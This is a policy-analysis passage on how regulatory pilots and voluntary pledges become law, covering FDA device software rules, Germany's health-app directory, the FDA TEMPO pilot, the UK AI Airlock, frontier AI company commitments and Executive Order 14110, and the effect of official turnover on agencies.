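The agency used the idea before it was written into statute. It had already accepted change control plans in De Novo decisions on genetic sequencing tests when, in February 2020, it authorized Caption Health's heart ultrasound software with one attached. *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices* (Lenz, 2021) describes the action plan that the agency published in January 2021 in response to the comments. The authorizations showed that reviewers could assess a plan, but there were too few to show whether products updated in this way stayed safe.

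Congress added section 515C to the device law on December 29, 2022. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* provides that a maker needs no supplemental application for a change consistent with an approved plan. As PolicyRisk summarizes the section, the same applies to 510(k) devices if the changed device remains substantially equivalent to the older product the maker originally compared it with. The FDA can require new labeling, performance checks and, if the device stops working as intended, a notice to users.

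Section 515C also requires a competitor seeking its own 510(k) clearance to compare its product only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions released under the predetermined change control plan. Otherwise each new product could be cleared as equivalent to an update that no reviewer had examined, and after several rounds the products on the market could differ greatly from anything the FDA had originally cleared.

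The agency then published draft guidance in 2023, a final version in December 2024 and a revised one in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that an authorized plan becomes part of the device's description. A company must file a new submission if a change is not in the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria. Congress codified these plans as an option that saves companies work, and companies that don't use one still have the ordinary duty to file.

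Section 515C probably matters more now than when it passed, because it explicitly authorizes the FDA to grant advance approval. Without it, the agency would have to defend advance approval as an interpretation of a 1976 statute, and the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision made such interpretations harder to defend.

### Cybersecurity, from advice to a condition of sale

In 2014, the FDA began using guidance to advise device makers on cybersecurity in their submissions. Reviewers could ask about security, but the statute had no specific requirement they could cite if a company resisted. In the year before Congress acted, the FBI warned that vulnerabilities in medical devices could affect patient safety and hospital operations, JD Supra noted.

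Section 524B, which Congress passed in the same 2022 act, covers "cyber devices". *It's the Law Now*, by the lawyers Won and Shapiro (2023), explains that a device with software that connects to the internet most likely qualifies. Its maker must have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale and be able to supply updates. The maker must also give the FDA a software bill of materials, a list of the components in the program. Health-ISAC (2023), a group that health organizations use to share information about security threats, quotes the statute as requiring such information "as the Secretary may require".

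Section 524B took effect on March 29, 2023, and that October the FDA added it to the checklist it uses to refuse incomplete submissions. The agency can now enforce the section by refusing to review a device when the company leaves out the required information, without inspecting anyone or proving that a flaw hurt a patient. Unlike the change control plan, section 524B imposes a new duty on companies, so it is the clearer example of voluntary advice becoming binding law.

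### Why these two passed

Both provisions were part of legislation that Congress could not easily let fail. Company fees fund part of the FDA's review work, and every five years Congress must renew the agency's power to collect them. Members therefore attach other FDA measures to the renewal. Covington's *Return of the UFA Riders* (2022) traces the 2022 measures to the Senate health committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which were working on that year's renewal. Negotiations stalled that summer, and Congress renewed the fees without the extra measures. Most of these measures returned in December in a $1.7 trillion, 4,126-page spending bill, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. FDA User Fee Riders Make It Across the Line* (2022). BioWorld called the cybersecurity section unusual for a bill of this type.

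A policy could still fail after being attached to a must-pass bill. The Senate committee's version of the fee renewal also contained the VALID Act, a broad reform of how the FDA regulates laboratory tests. It would have let a developer get a type of technology certified and then sell tests of that type without a separate review of each, an approach similar to precertification. Many hospital and academic laboratories opposed the reform, and Congress left it out of the December bill.

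The two provisions that survived were much narrower, and no organized group defended the problems they addressed. Change control plans spared companies repeated submissions without changing the standard for safety and effectiveness. Cybersecurity rules cost companies money, but many makers were probably already doing some of the work because FDA reviewers asked about it. The FDA wanted both provisions. It had proposed the plans itself, and in 2018 it said it would ask Congress for the power to require security updates and a list of software components.

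Evidence from trials played a small part in the passage of these policies. Neither went through a formal pilot with a comparison group, and Congress had no measurements of how plans or software lists affected patients. Legislators did have a specific text to vote on, and the FDA had not prepared one for precertification.

### Germany puts the trial inside the law

Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 lets doctors prescribe certain health apps, which statutory health insurers pay for. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which ones enter the directory of eligible apps. An app must already meet European device safety rules, so the trial concerns whether it helps patients enough to justify public funding.

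A maker that can already prove its app's benefit gets a permanent listing. Otherwise, it may apply for a provisional listing by submitting a plausible case that the app will help and a study plan from an independent institution. Insurers pay for the app while the maker gathers evidence, normally for 12 months, though BfArM can allow up to 12 more. BfArM then makes the listing permanent or removes the app.

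The directory opened in 2020 and had admitted just under 70 apps by the end of 2024, most of them provisionally at first. Around ten had left, some because they could not show a benefit and others because their makers withdrew them. More than half of the admitted apps had a permanent listing, and the remaining listed apps were on trial.

This record is better evidence that the deadline for proving benefit works than that the apps do. BfArM, the German regulator, has removed apps that patients were using, which regulators running open-ended pilots seldom have to do. But patients in these studies usually know whether they have the app, and those who expect to feel better may report fewer symptoms. Insurers have also complained about paying for unproven apps at prices that makers could set themselves in the first year.

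### TEMPO

The FDA announced its newest digital health pilot in December 2025. The agency's notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), links the pilot to ACCESS, an experimental model in which Medicare pays for measurable improvements in chronic conditions. A company in TEMPO can offer its device to patients in ACCESS before the FDA has authorized it for that use. The FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, which can include review before sale and the rules on experimental devices. In return, the company collects data on patient outcomes, shares it with the FDA and eventually applies for authorization.

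This design avoids several of the precertification pilot's problems. Choosing not to enforce a rule requires no new statute. The FDA relied on paperwork approvals it already held, so it could plan for about ten companies in each of four areas of care instead of nine in total. It sought companies of all sizes and levels of maturity, and participants get an early route to paying customers.

Recruitment has been slow. The FDA named its first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, on July 22, 2026, more than six months after it began taking applications. MedTech Dive reported in August that Limbic and SonderMind had joined. Along with Dexcom and Cadence, whose software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, that made four participants. Limbic's product is an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone under a clinician's supervision. The FDA's *Participant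 Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses.

The published design is stronger for each device than for the pilot as a whole. Companies propose performance goals, a statistical plan, a date for their marketing application and regular interim reports. The FDA has not published a comparison group, a measure of success for the approach itself or an end date for the pilot. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* noted that the agency also had not specified how much evidence a company needs to be admitted. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, found that Dexcom, Cadence and SonderMind had published little about their study designs.

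Even a full pilot would leave a lot of uncertainty about the approach. If all 40 devices avoided a serious safety failure, the FDA could rule out only failure rates above about 7%, using the formula for trials without a failure. Each device may have thousands of patients, so the FDA could learn a good deal about that device, but much less about the next company it excuses from review.

### Britain's AI Airlock

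Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 as a sandbox for medical AI. Taking part did not amount to approval. The first phase covered five products, including software that drafts parts of radiology reports and a system for monitoring AI tools in hospitals. The MHRA, the companies and health service staff worked on problems such as detecting invented statements in a report and explaining a prediction to a doctor. A second phase with seven products followed in 2025.

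The Airlock is a process pilot in Jowell's sense, suited to finding out which questions a regulator should ask. The table compares it with TEMPO and the German scheme.

| | German app directory | TEMPO | AI Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Each app's study compares patients with and without it | None set for the pilot | None |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Study plan before provisional listing | Goals proposed by each company, none for the pilot | Questions to explore, no pass mark |
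| Cases | Just under 70 apps by the end of 2024 | Up to about 40 planned, four by late August 2026 | Five, then seven |
| Decision rule | Permanent listing or removal | None for the pilot | None |
| End date | 12 months, or up to 24 | None | Set for each phase |

The MHRA can use what it learned from the Airlock in its advice and in proposals for new device regulations. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend how Britain should regulate AI in healthcare, and the commission can draw on the Airlock's findings.

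### Generative AI starts the cycle again

In August 2026 the FDA published another discussion paper, asking for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, asked for change control plans and for sandboxes run jointly by federal and state authorities.

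The FDA already has statutory authority for change control plans, because section 515C does not limit them to particular types of software. But a plan needs a test that a new version can fail, and that is hard to write for software that holds therapy conversations. A maker can count how many misplaced feeding tubes an algorithm finds in 200 X-rays, but a therapy conversation has no single right answer to score against a threshold.

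## Frontier AI pledges and the US executive order, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 no US agency had clear statutory authority to review frontier AI models before their release, as the FDA does for new drugs, and Congress had passed no law granting it. The Biden administration first obtained promises from the companies that build these models, then used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from them.

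### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

1. test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outsiders (a practice known as red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
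3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. research societal risks such as bias
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited its promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 had not promised to test it. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the September version covered any model more powerful than the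 signatory's own best.

The commitments carried no penalty. Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a public promise, but much of the wording was too vague for a company to clearly violate. In the seventh commitment, for instance, companies committed "generally" to empowering their safety teams and protecting children.

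The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

### Reports under a Korean War statute

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Among other things, it told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters'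 location and capacity.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences, the limit was 10^23. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would reach the general threshold in

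10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Developers can estimate how much computing a model will require before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But that amount doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

The order required companies to report but did not require them to pass a test or wait for approval. These requirements overlapped with the second and third White House commitments, so the administration had made part of a voluntary scheme compulsory just over three months after announcing it.

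A president can't require companies to report information without a statute, and no AI statute existed. The AI order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies, with fines or prison for those that willfully refuse. The Commerce Department had used this power for decades to survey industries that supply the military. Like NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the AI order used an existing power, so the government could start asking questions without first writing a rule.

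Critics thought the Defense Production Act was a poor fit for the order. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, pointed out that worries about discrimination and job losses had helped drive the order, while its testing and reporting section relied on a law meant to ensure the nation's defense. But that section dealt with models that could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, and the order handled discrimination elsewhere, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Other opponents objected to the regulation itself, and the Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation".

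A harder legal question was whether the Commerce Department could require continuing reports from AI developers under a power it had mostly used to survey particular industries. The question became more pressing in September 2024, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, having run a pilot survey earlier that year. Under the proposal, a company would report if it planned within six months to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquire a computing cluster above a set size. It would then answer the bureau's questions about safety tests and security.

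After *Loper Bright*, decided less than three months earlier, the department would have had to persuade a court that its reading of the 1950 Defense Production Act was the best one. A challenger could also have cited the stock-fee case, which the SEC lost because it had imposed a costly experiment just to find out whether there was a problem. The bureau had a stronger defense than the SEC, because the act expressly allows the government to collect information, and filing reports disrupts a business much less than new limits on its prices do.

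No court decided whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the Bureau of Industry and Security the power to issue the rule it had proposed. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission did not change the bureau's power under the act. The proposal stalled because the new administration did not pursue it.

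### A testing institute without a statute

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. The institute could not order a company to hand over a model. Because Congress had not passed a law creating the institute or defining its job, a later administration could rename it and change its purpose without a vote, as happened in 2025.

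In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published findings on the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, but they set no pass mark and could not have stopped either release.

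Individual agreements still worked better than a general promise. At a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

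Most of the White House signatories had no such agreement. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 had joined the US institute's consortium, a forum for companies, universities and others, but saw no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, because of the two companies' 2024 agreements.

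### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France the following February. The signatories included most of the leading US developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed three days before the deadline, bringing the total to 20.

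AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, sets out what a framework should contain. Each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it reduced the risk
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
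- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not

The last promise is stronger than anything in the White House text, but it depends on a threshold that the company chooses. Companies agreed to take advice "as appropriate" from their governments. They could withhold details if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons. Their commitments set no penalty and named nobody to decide whether a company had crossed a threshold.

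The pledge probably led at least Meta and xAI to release their frameworks sooner. Meta published its first one a week before the deadline, and xAI released a draft that same month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the pledge cannot have prompted those frameworks.

### Three attempts to check compliance

Neither the White House nor the hosts of the Seoul summit set up a system for measuring compliance, so outsiders built their own. Besides Wang and colleagues, the main attempts came from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme AI risks, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) about twice a year.

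| | Wang and colleagues | Seoul Commitment Tracker | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Safety practices in general |
| Companies | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Evidence up to | December 31, 2024 | February 2025 | June 3, 2026 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Letter grades | 37 indicators, letter grades from seven outside experts |
| Best result | 83% (OpenAI) | B- (Anthropic) | C+ (Anthropic) |
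| Worst result | 13% (Apple) | F (six companies) | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

Wang and colleagues turned excerpts from the commitments into indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators.

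The study relied on public documents, so it had to treat missing documents as missing evidence of compliance. Yet only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models. The problem is worst for the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores it reports.) Some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Others, such as Salesforce, had little reason to make the promise, since protecting frontier models is not central to their business. Reports to the government under Order 14110 could have covered security measures that companies would not make public for fear of helping thieves.

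High scores can mislead too. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise anyway. The scorers also gave credit for a step toward a pledge even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta received the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

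Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The Forum's founders were already among the companies doing the most safety work, so this gap does not show that joining made members safer. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much any company changed because of its pledge.

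The tracker's question was easier to answer because a framework either existed by February 10, 2025 or did not. Ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitment. Judging a framework's quality took more interpretation, and the letter grades are The Midas Project's opinion. It found the risk thresholds vague even at the companies that scored well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later assessment of 12 developers, similarly found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

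Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published a framework by June 2026. The other two, Z.ai and Mistral, had not, nearly 16 months after the deadline. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. It is hard to determine whether this broke the Seoul commitments, since companies could change their approach if they explained why.

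Unlike the other two, the institute also sent companies a questionnaire, and five answered. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The White House commitments did not cover this, because they tied testing to public release. The institute cannot check the companies' answers and has to assume they are true.

Its grades depend on who awards them, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panel members share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Neither point changes the finding that Mistral signed a pledge to publish a framework and had not published one.

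### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of pledges argue that legislators can use them as models. Laura Caroli makes this case in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. The state bills that stayed close to industry practice became law, while stricter ones such as California's SB 1047 did not. Many of the bills also set a high computing threshold, which Caroli traces to Order 14110, so part of the order influenced legislation after its reporting duty had ended.

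Her comparison shows that law and practice agree, but not that the pledges caused the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were already writing frameworks before Seoul, and lawmakers could have copied those directly. Still, the commitments spread the practice to companies that had no framework and gave governments a common description of what one should contain.

The opposing argument is that a pledge relieves the pressure to legislate. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. Governments can use pledges the same way. When Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

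To show that the pledges delayed binding law, one would have to show that a legislature would have acted sooner without them. In Washington the timing is evidence against delay, since the administration ordered compulsory reports little more than three months after the first companies signed. Congress passed no frontier AI law in those years, but it had also failed to pass the driverless-car bills of 2017, which suggests that it can stall even without pledges. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the security think tank's director of studies, welcomed the pledges but wrote that they "must lead towards future binding regulations".

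Companies' retreat from their promises to pause is a stronger reason to legislate quickly. A company that stops work alone loses ground to its rivals, so even if it made its promise sincerely, it has reason to weaken it as competition grows. A law that binds every major developer removes much of that disadvantage. Legislators who wait for a settled industry practice to copy may find that companies have already weakened it.

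## Turnover of officials and administrations, 2017 to 2026

The proposed reporting rule for AI developers stalled once the officials who wanted it had left office, and turnover may explain other failures too. A pilot may depend on a sponsor, usually the official who started it, who defends it against critics and budget cuts, remembers why it took the form it did, and pushes its results into the agency's queue of planned rules. A successor can let the pilot lapse by doing nothing. If this is right, pilots should stall soon after their sponsors leave, even when the results are good, and do better where the sponsors stay.

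"Turnover" can mean a loss of staff, a vacancy at the top, or a new government with different aims, and an agency can go through one of these without the others. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) gives two examples from Donald Trump's first term. Four people served as secretary of veterans affairs, confirmed or acting, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a single leader for all four years, whom the Senate never confirmed.

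### Staff, vacancies and new governments

Staff matter because writing a rule takes people who know both the subject and the procedure. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, scored agencies on the size, expertise and experience of their policymaking workforce. He then followed 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed in the first terms of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Trump. The agencies finished 64% of them before the term ended. At any given moment, an agency one standard deviation above the average score was 57% more likely to finish a pending rule, and an agency one standard deviation below it was about 26% less likely. If an average agency leaves 36% of its rules unfinished, these rates imply roughly

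1 − 0.36^1.57 ≈ 80% finished by an agency with a strong staff

1 − 0.36^0.74 ≈ 53% finished by an agency with a weak one

Bednar also found that the usual means of presidential control did little to help agencies with weak staffs finish their rules. But the agencies' scores barely changed over the three presidencies, so he was comparing strong agencies with weak ones and could not observe what happens when one agency suddenly loses many of its people.

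NBER (2017), summarizing research by Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, reports that the departure rate of senior career executives rises by 20%, or 1.6 percentage points, after a new administration starts, which implies an increase from about 8% a year to 9.6%. The effect is larger where an agency's views differ from the president's. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) estimates that political factors raise senior turnover by 30.9% in some agencies during a president's first three years. Losses under the second Trump administration have gone well beyond those of an ordinary transition. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* reports that the corps of senior career executives is at its smallest in at least 25 years.

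For vacancies at the top, the best evidence comes from a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated how well agencies they worked with carried out their missions. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, compared the ratings of 125 agencies with the number of months their Senate-confirmed posts had stood vacant. Each year of vacancy went with a rating 0.14 to 0.17 points lower, on a scale from −1.96 to 1.41. A second version of their model lets the effect change over time. By its coefficients, a vacancy of *m* months changes the rating by about

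−0.029*m* + 0.0004*m*²

The drop is therefore about 0.29 points in the first year, 0.18 in the second and 0.06 in the third. Staff and outsiders may eventually treat the acting head as permanent.

Richardson and his colleagues offer an explanation that fits pilots well. Acting heads avoid projects they will not be around to finish, career staff hesitate to work on something the next head may drop, and Congress and outside groups wait to see who gets the job. Turning a pilot into a rule takes years and needs all of these people. The results are only correlations, though, and troubled agencies may have a harder time finding nominees. In the same models, each additional change of leader went with a slightly higher rating, so there is little sign that changing leaders is harmful in itself.

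A new administration's most direct effect is on pending rules. Recent administrations have typically told agencies to stop work on their predecessors' pending rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. O'Connell's *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008) describes an August 1992 proposal to loosen the limits on truck drivers' working hours. It drew 67,922 comments and petition signatures, and the Clinton administration withdrew it two weeks after taking office. Eight years later, Andrew Card, the transportation secretary behind that proposal, sent the memo that froze Clinton's unfinished rules, this time as George W. Bush's chief of staff. O'Connell also found, in data from 1983 to 2003, that some agencies withdrew more proposals after Congress changed hands than after a new president took office.

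Under Trump in 2025, agencies formally withdrew 402 of the rules they had inherited. They also moved 222 rules at the proposal stage and 113 at the final stage to a list of long-term actions, meaning they expected no progress on them within a year. These counts come from *Trump Regulatory Agenda Swings the Pendulum Against Crucial Protections*, an analysis of official data by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. The group did not count withdrawals and delays after earlier transitions, so its figures illustrate how a new administration can drop or delay inherited rules, but not how unusual 2025 was.

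### The record in three fields

| Date | Change | Where the experiment stood |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Mark Rosekind, NHTSA's last confirmed head for five years, leaves | Safety assessment letter not yet in use |
| April 2019 | FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb leaves | Precertification tests just beginning |
| Spring 2022 | Bakul Patel, the FDA's digital health chief, leaves | Precertification pilot months from its end |
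| May to September 2022 | Steven Cliff serves as NHTSA's confirmed head | Crash-reporting order in force |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | AI reporting rule proposed, not final |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, first director of the AI Safety Institute, leaves | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| June 3, 2025 | Commerce Department renames the institute | The same agreements |
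| September 18, 2025 | Senate confirms Jonathan Morrison to head NHTSA | Voluntary national program proposed, not final |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall directs the renamed institute | Testing continues |

### NHTSA: a vacancy of more than eight years

NHTSA had a confirmed administrator for less than four of the 104 months between January 2017 and September 2025. Before the Senate confirmed Cliff on May 26, 2022, it had approved no one for the job since January 2017, Claims Journal (2022) reported. Cliff left that September to run California's air regulator, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Needs a New Chief With Road Deaths at 20-Year High*. The Senate approved the next confirmed administrator, Morrison, three years later, in a single 51–47 vote that also covered two other transportation officials (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy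 Applauds Confirmation of Administrators*, 2025).

NHTSA still issued the guidance on safety self-assessments, launched AV TEST and ordered companies to report crashes while it had no confirmed head. None of these measures needed a new rule, so the vacancy may have affected which tools the agency chose. Leaders who did not know how long they would stay could be expected to choose such measures. The plan to turn most of the crash-reporting order into a rule appeared in the department's agenda in July 2026, ten months after Morrison's confirmation.

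But NHTSA was also slow when it had a confirmed head. Laws passed in 2012 and 2015 required it to write 22 rules. By April 2022 it had finished six, all late, according to GAO's *Implementing Leading Practices Could Improve Management of Mandated Rulemakings and Reports* (2022). Many of the overdue items were already more than four years behind schedule in September 2020, when three House Democrats asked for an investigation, according to Claims Journal's *House Lawmakers Seek Review of Delayed Auto Safety Rules* (2020). Those deadlines had therefore passed before the vacancy began.

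In their letter requesting the investigation, lawmakers wrote that NHTSA had denied that vacancies in its rulemaking, research and statistics offices contributed to the delays (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2020). They found this "hard to believe". GAO's interviews partly support the lawmakers, because agency officials and outside experts cited resources as a factor, along with the complexity of the issues and each administration's priorities.

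Staffing is a bigger problem now. NHTSA reportedly had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Morrison has the standing of a confirmed administrator but 30% fewer employees than the agency had at its peak. Based on Bednar's findings, a smaller and less experienced staff should slow the crash-reporting rule even if the administration wants it.

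A change of leadership does not always erase an agency's memory. Morrison was NHTSA's chief counsel from 2017 to 2021, according to NHTSA's *Jonathan Morrison*, so he knew the self-assessments and AV TEST from the inside. Yet in 2026, with Morrison as its confirmed administrator, NHTSA withdrew the voluntary program it had proposed before he took that post, and his experience did not protect a pilot that the government did not want.

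### The FDA: the sponsors stayed and the pilot lapsed

Six people led the FDA during the precertification pilot, counting acting heads. The pilot seems not to have depended on the commissioner, since it ran for three years after Gottlieb left in 2019. It probably lasted because the people closest to it had stayed. Jeffrey Shuren directed the FDA's device center from 2009 to 2024, and Patel was in charge of digital health for most of the pilot.

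Long-serving sponsors kept the pilot going but did not make it succeed. Its inconsistent reviews and lack of legal authority were clear by 2020, so Patel's departure in 2022 cannot have caused them.

Patel's departure might explain why the final report called for legislation without describing it. But three months after that report, Congress enacted the device center's change control plans and cybersecurity requirements. Even without Patel, the center could get a policy into law when it had a specific text and a bill to attach it to.

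Large staff cuts at the FDA did not end its experiments either. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees, though it said it would spare device reviewers. The FDA still revised its guidance on change control plans that August and announced the TEMPO pilot in December, after Shuren had also left. TEMPO avoided several of precertification's legal problems, so the agency probably retained some of that pilot's lessons despite the departures. The FDA had published those lessons in its final report, and a written record may matter more to a later pilot than whether the earlier pilot's sponsors are still in their jobs.

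### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Aims changed most sharply in AI policy. Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed Order 14179, which required officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Kelly left the AI Safety Institute within weeks. In June the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describing it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

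The institute's job changed with its name. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in the US government. A presentation by NIST (2026) that March listed its focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favor of US AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of US AI
- protecting US AI from adversaries

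The list does not mention testing models for severe risks before release, which had been the main purpose of the 2024 agreements.

CAISI kept testing models and signed agreements with more companies in 2026, although the sponsor theory implies that the earlier agreements should have been easy to lose. They were voluntary, no statute protected the institute, and both its director and the president who had backed it had left. The most likely reason is that the new officials had their own uses for the institute. A government that wants to compare American models with Chinese ones, or to keep adversaries from exploiting them, needs people who can test them. A pilot can therefore survive the loss of its sponsor if the successor has a use for it, but the successor then decides its purpose.

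CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. While Burns was still onboarding, the department picked Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20. MeriTalk identified Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as his temporary replacement. Raman was sworn in at NIST only on June 30 (ANSI, 2026), so he took on CAISI about three weeks into his main job.

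The research on vacancies covers posts that require Senate confirmation, and the CAISI directorship is not one of them. If its reasoning still applies, an acting director who also runs another agency will maintain existing agreements but is unlikely to start a long campaign for a statute.

### What a new government could not undo

Measures based on statute survived the 2025 change of administration better than those that depended on the president. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 himself, but undoing the FDA's change control plans or its cybersecurity requirements would have taken an act of Congress. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which rests on the Safety Act, also survived, although the agency loosened it in June 2025.

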